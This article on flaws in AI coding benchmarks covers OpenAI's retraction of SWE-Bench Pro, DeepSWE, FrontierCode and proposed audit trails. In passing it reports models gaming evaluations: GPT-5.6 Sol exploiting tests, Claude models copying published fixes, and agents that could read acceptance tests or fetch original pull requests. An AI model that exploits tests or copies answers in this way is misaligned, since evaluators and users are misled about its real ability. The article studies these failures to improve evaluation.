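Some users doubted that OpenAI's motive was quality control. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese article whose title begins "Double standard?!", collects complaints from the social network X. The critics pointed out that OpenAI disowned the benchmark just after Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 had passed GPT-5.5 on it, and they accused the company of trusting the benchmark only when it won.

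The dates partly support the accusation. In December 2025, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2-Codex with a SWE-Bench Pro score of 56.4%, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) described as the best of any coding model launched by then. OpenAI recommended the benchmark two months later. By June, OpenAI's best reported score was 58.6%, compared with 80.3% for Anthropic. The system card for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, is dated the day after the retraction.

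OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also did unusually badly on SWE-Bench Pro. In a table of June results from R&D World (2026), it trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 10.6 points on that benchmark but led by 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The newsletter article *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that GPT-5.5 also led Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, 70% to 58%.

But others had found the faults before OpenAI had any reason to publicize them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Datacurve's study of the grader followed in May, although Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark. The strongest confirmation came from Scale AI, which repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 public tasks in its own benchmark despite having an interest in defending it.

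OpenAI also passed up two arguments that would have helped it more. It didn't recommend a replacement, although DeepSWE was already available and had GPT-5.5 in first place. Nor did it make an issue of copied fixes, which Datacurve had found in Claude models' attempts but not in those of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Leaving out the copied fixes may have been prudent, since Scale AI's researchers later often caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting the test.

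OpenAI probably had an interest in the retraction, and it was right about the faults. That interest may explain the timing of its audit. It could also have affected how strictly the reviewers treated borderline tasks, which outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not released its labels.

### Who still reports the score

After the retraction, Anthropic continued to report SWE-Bench Pro scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both scores are on the original benchmark, without Scale AI's repairs, and the system card for Fable 5.1 does not specify the harness or the set of tasks.

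OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-Bench Pro scores. Its coding results for GPT-6 Astra include DeepSWE v1.1, FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4.0, but no version of SWE-Bench Pro. Meta also promoted a DeepSWE result that week, 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, according to the AI software company Vellum.

Each company's choice suits its own models, since Anthropic leads on SWE-Bench Pro and OpenAI trails. But OpenAI's new selection also includes FrontierCode 1.1, where its own table shows Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on both sets of tasks, though by less than half a point. Publishing a loss that narrow harms a company much less than publishing a 20-point gap.

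### DeepSWE

DeepSWE's makers tried to avoid SWE-Bench Pro's main faults by writing its 113 tasks and their tests from scratch. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, the tasks draw on 91 repositories in five languages, but none is adapted from an existing commit or pull request. Models therefore had no published fix to memorize or look up when the benchmark came out. The handwritten tests check what the software does, regardless of how the code is organized.

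One task involves ABS, a small programming language. ABS already lets a user take part of a list by giving a start and an end, as in `value[start:end]`. The model has to add a third number, the step, so that a user can, for example, take every second item. A test for this feature can run a short ABS program and check the output. It doesn't need to call any function the model wrote, so the model can't fail by giving a function the wrong name.

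The protection against memorization weakens with time because Datacurve has published the tasks, and developers could include them or their solutions in the training data of later models. Tests of behavior can also check too little of it. Yao and colleagues found faults in many of the solutions that had passed DeepSWE.

DeepSWE also stopped separating the best models within about four months. In OpenAI's September table, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on version 1.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8%, Claude Opus 5 73.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 72.7%. The benchmark has 113 tasks, so a single run at that level has a 95% margin of error of about ±8 points. Repeated runs would reduce the margin, but the choice of tasks would still leave too much uncertainty to rank these four. Artificial Analysis found the opposite order for OpenAI's two models, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 72% and GPT-6 Astra at 68%.

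Another criticism is that DeepSWE had its own leak. Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, a short summary on a site that curates AI news, claims that DeepSWE "had to retract its own scores". It explains that testers had added the grading tests to the environment before the agent started, "allowing the model to see the acceptance tests."

Mentat's account does not establish that Datacurve made this mistake. It attributes the withdrawn scores to "an auditor" without naming the auditor or the model. It also describes DeepSWE's tasks as real fixes, which contradicts Datacurve's statement that they are new. If the account is accurate, the error was in how someone ran the benchmark and would not affect other results. It would still be serious, because a model that can read the tests has access to every name and value they require.

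The September update, version 1.1, kept the 113 tasks but changed the environments and began checking each submitted solution in isolation from the agent's workspace. Scale AI made a similar change in SWE-Bench Pro V2.

### FrontierCode and mergeable code

Even fair and thorough tests leave out much of what a project's maintainers look for, which helps explain METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as a reason for building a benchmark around whether maintainers would accept a change. It applies the finding to both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, although METR studied only SWE-bench Verified. The finding probably carries over, since both benchmarks grade solutions with tests from past changes, but the rejection rate could differ for SWE-Bench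 Pro's larger tasks.

Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. For the first version, released in June 2026, they recruited more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks for projects the developers maintain. Each developer spent over 40 hours per task. The developers marked some grading criteria as blocking, meaning that they would not merge a change that failed one, and a solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Other criteria, such as readability, affect only how high a passing solution scores.

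Several of the grading methods address faults found in SWE-Bench Pro:

- If a correct solution uses a different function name from the one in the tests, a language model edits the tests to match before they run. The tool may also edit the solution's code, so a mistake by that model could let a faulty solution pass.
- The agent has to write tests of its own, which must fail on the original code. This catches tests that would pass whether or not the agent had fixed anything.
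- Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution and then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. The first attempt can expose a lenient test and the second an overly strict one.

The last step is the most important improvement, because SWE-Bench Pro's automatic check could not reveal either fault. Lu and colleagues say the resulting error rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but they describe this figure in one place as measuring false positives and in another as measuring both kinds of error.

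Version 2.0 followed on October 27. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the new version draws on 55% more repositories than version 1.1 and that its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally merged, often because reviewers had found mistakes in the original, so copying the published fix is less likely to earn full marks.

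The new version separates the leading models more clearly than the old one:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

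In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a higher score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis explains that a solution with no blocking fault receives between 70% and 100%, so these percentages are not pass rates. A score of 45.5% means that between 45.5% and 65% of attempts passed. With only 132 tasks, the gap of 2.7 points between the top two models in the table could easily be due to chance.

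FrontierCode's main weakness comes from its purpose, which is to grade models on requirements that the request leaves out, on the theory that a good programmer would infer them. OpenAI counted a SWE-Bench Pro task as broken when such a requirement could not reasonably be inferred, so FrontierCode's fairness depends on whether its own unstated requirements can be.

In Cognition's own example, the request is to create a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user would see identical text, but the solution failed a blocking criterion and scored zero. Cognition's objection is reasonable, because the message will split in two if someone later changes where the helper sends warnings. A maintainer might well ask for a correction,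 but giving working code no credit is harsher, and an agent that could respond to the maintainer's comment would fix the problem quickly.

Extra instructions also affect scores on this kind of test. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 1.1, it added a message telling the model to follow the project's conventions, avoid unrelated changes and aim for "clean, mergeable code." OpenAI disclosed this in a footnote, where it said that the message resembles one Codex normally uses and that the wording was not tuned for the benchmark. The message still gives the model some of the preferences it is supposed to infer on FrontierCode.

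Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot audit them as Aggarwal and Hu audited SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition also has business ties to the companies whose models it ranks. Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, praises GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's launch post and says Cognition is adding the model to Devin.

Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark separately, which provides some check on the scores but not on the tasks. Its agents have internet access, so a scanner looks for signs that an agent opened the original pull request or downloaded the fix, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviews less certain cases. Confirmed copying scores zero, and Artificial Analysis publishes the share of attempts that lose a passing grade this way.

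### Ganhotra's proposal for audit trails

When one benchmark replaces another, buyers still don't know whether they can trust the new one. In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule for all benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He imagines an engineering director who reorganizes a team around a model because a sales deck advertises a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified, and who doesn't know that OpenAI has disowned the test.

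The audit trail would accompany every published score and disclose:

- how people reviewed the tasks, what they found and which tasks they removed;
- which unstated names and other details the hidden tests require;
- what the publisher did to limit leaks of the answers;
- how much uncertainty remains in the score;
- a second score on any part of the benchmark known to be cleaner.

Researchers have already tried parts of this in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a leak check on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. They picked 20 tasks by a fixed random procedure and searched the web twice for each, once for the task's identification number and once for a distinctive phrase from its request. The researchers then checked the top ten results for the task and its solution. They treated a match only as a lead until a person confirmed it, and recorded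 the answer as unknown where evidence was missing. A publisher could repeat such a check every few months with little effort.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) estimates the uncertainty in rankings from records of which tasks each system passed, which public leaderboards already publish. It compares systems two at a time on the same tasks and groups those whose difference could be due to chance. At the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, this was true of all 29 pairs it tested, although the leaderboard shows ranks from 1 to 8. A publisher that followed this method would replace those ranks with a single group.

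An audit trail would not have prevented the trouble with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published its review procedure and results in 2024, and 18 months later it found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks. The trail would need updates as stronger models expose new problems. Listing every hidden requirement would also let developers train their models on the list.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders know least about. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI reports a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but doesn't say what the tasks are or who checked them. Publishing the tasks would expose them to contamination, but OpenAI could keep them private and still report how many tasks reviewers rejected, how often the reviewers agreed and how often the tests misgraded a sample of solutions.
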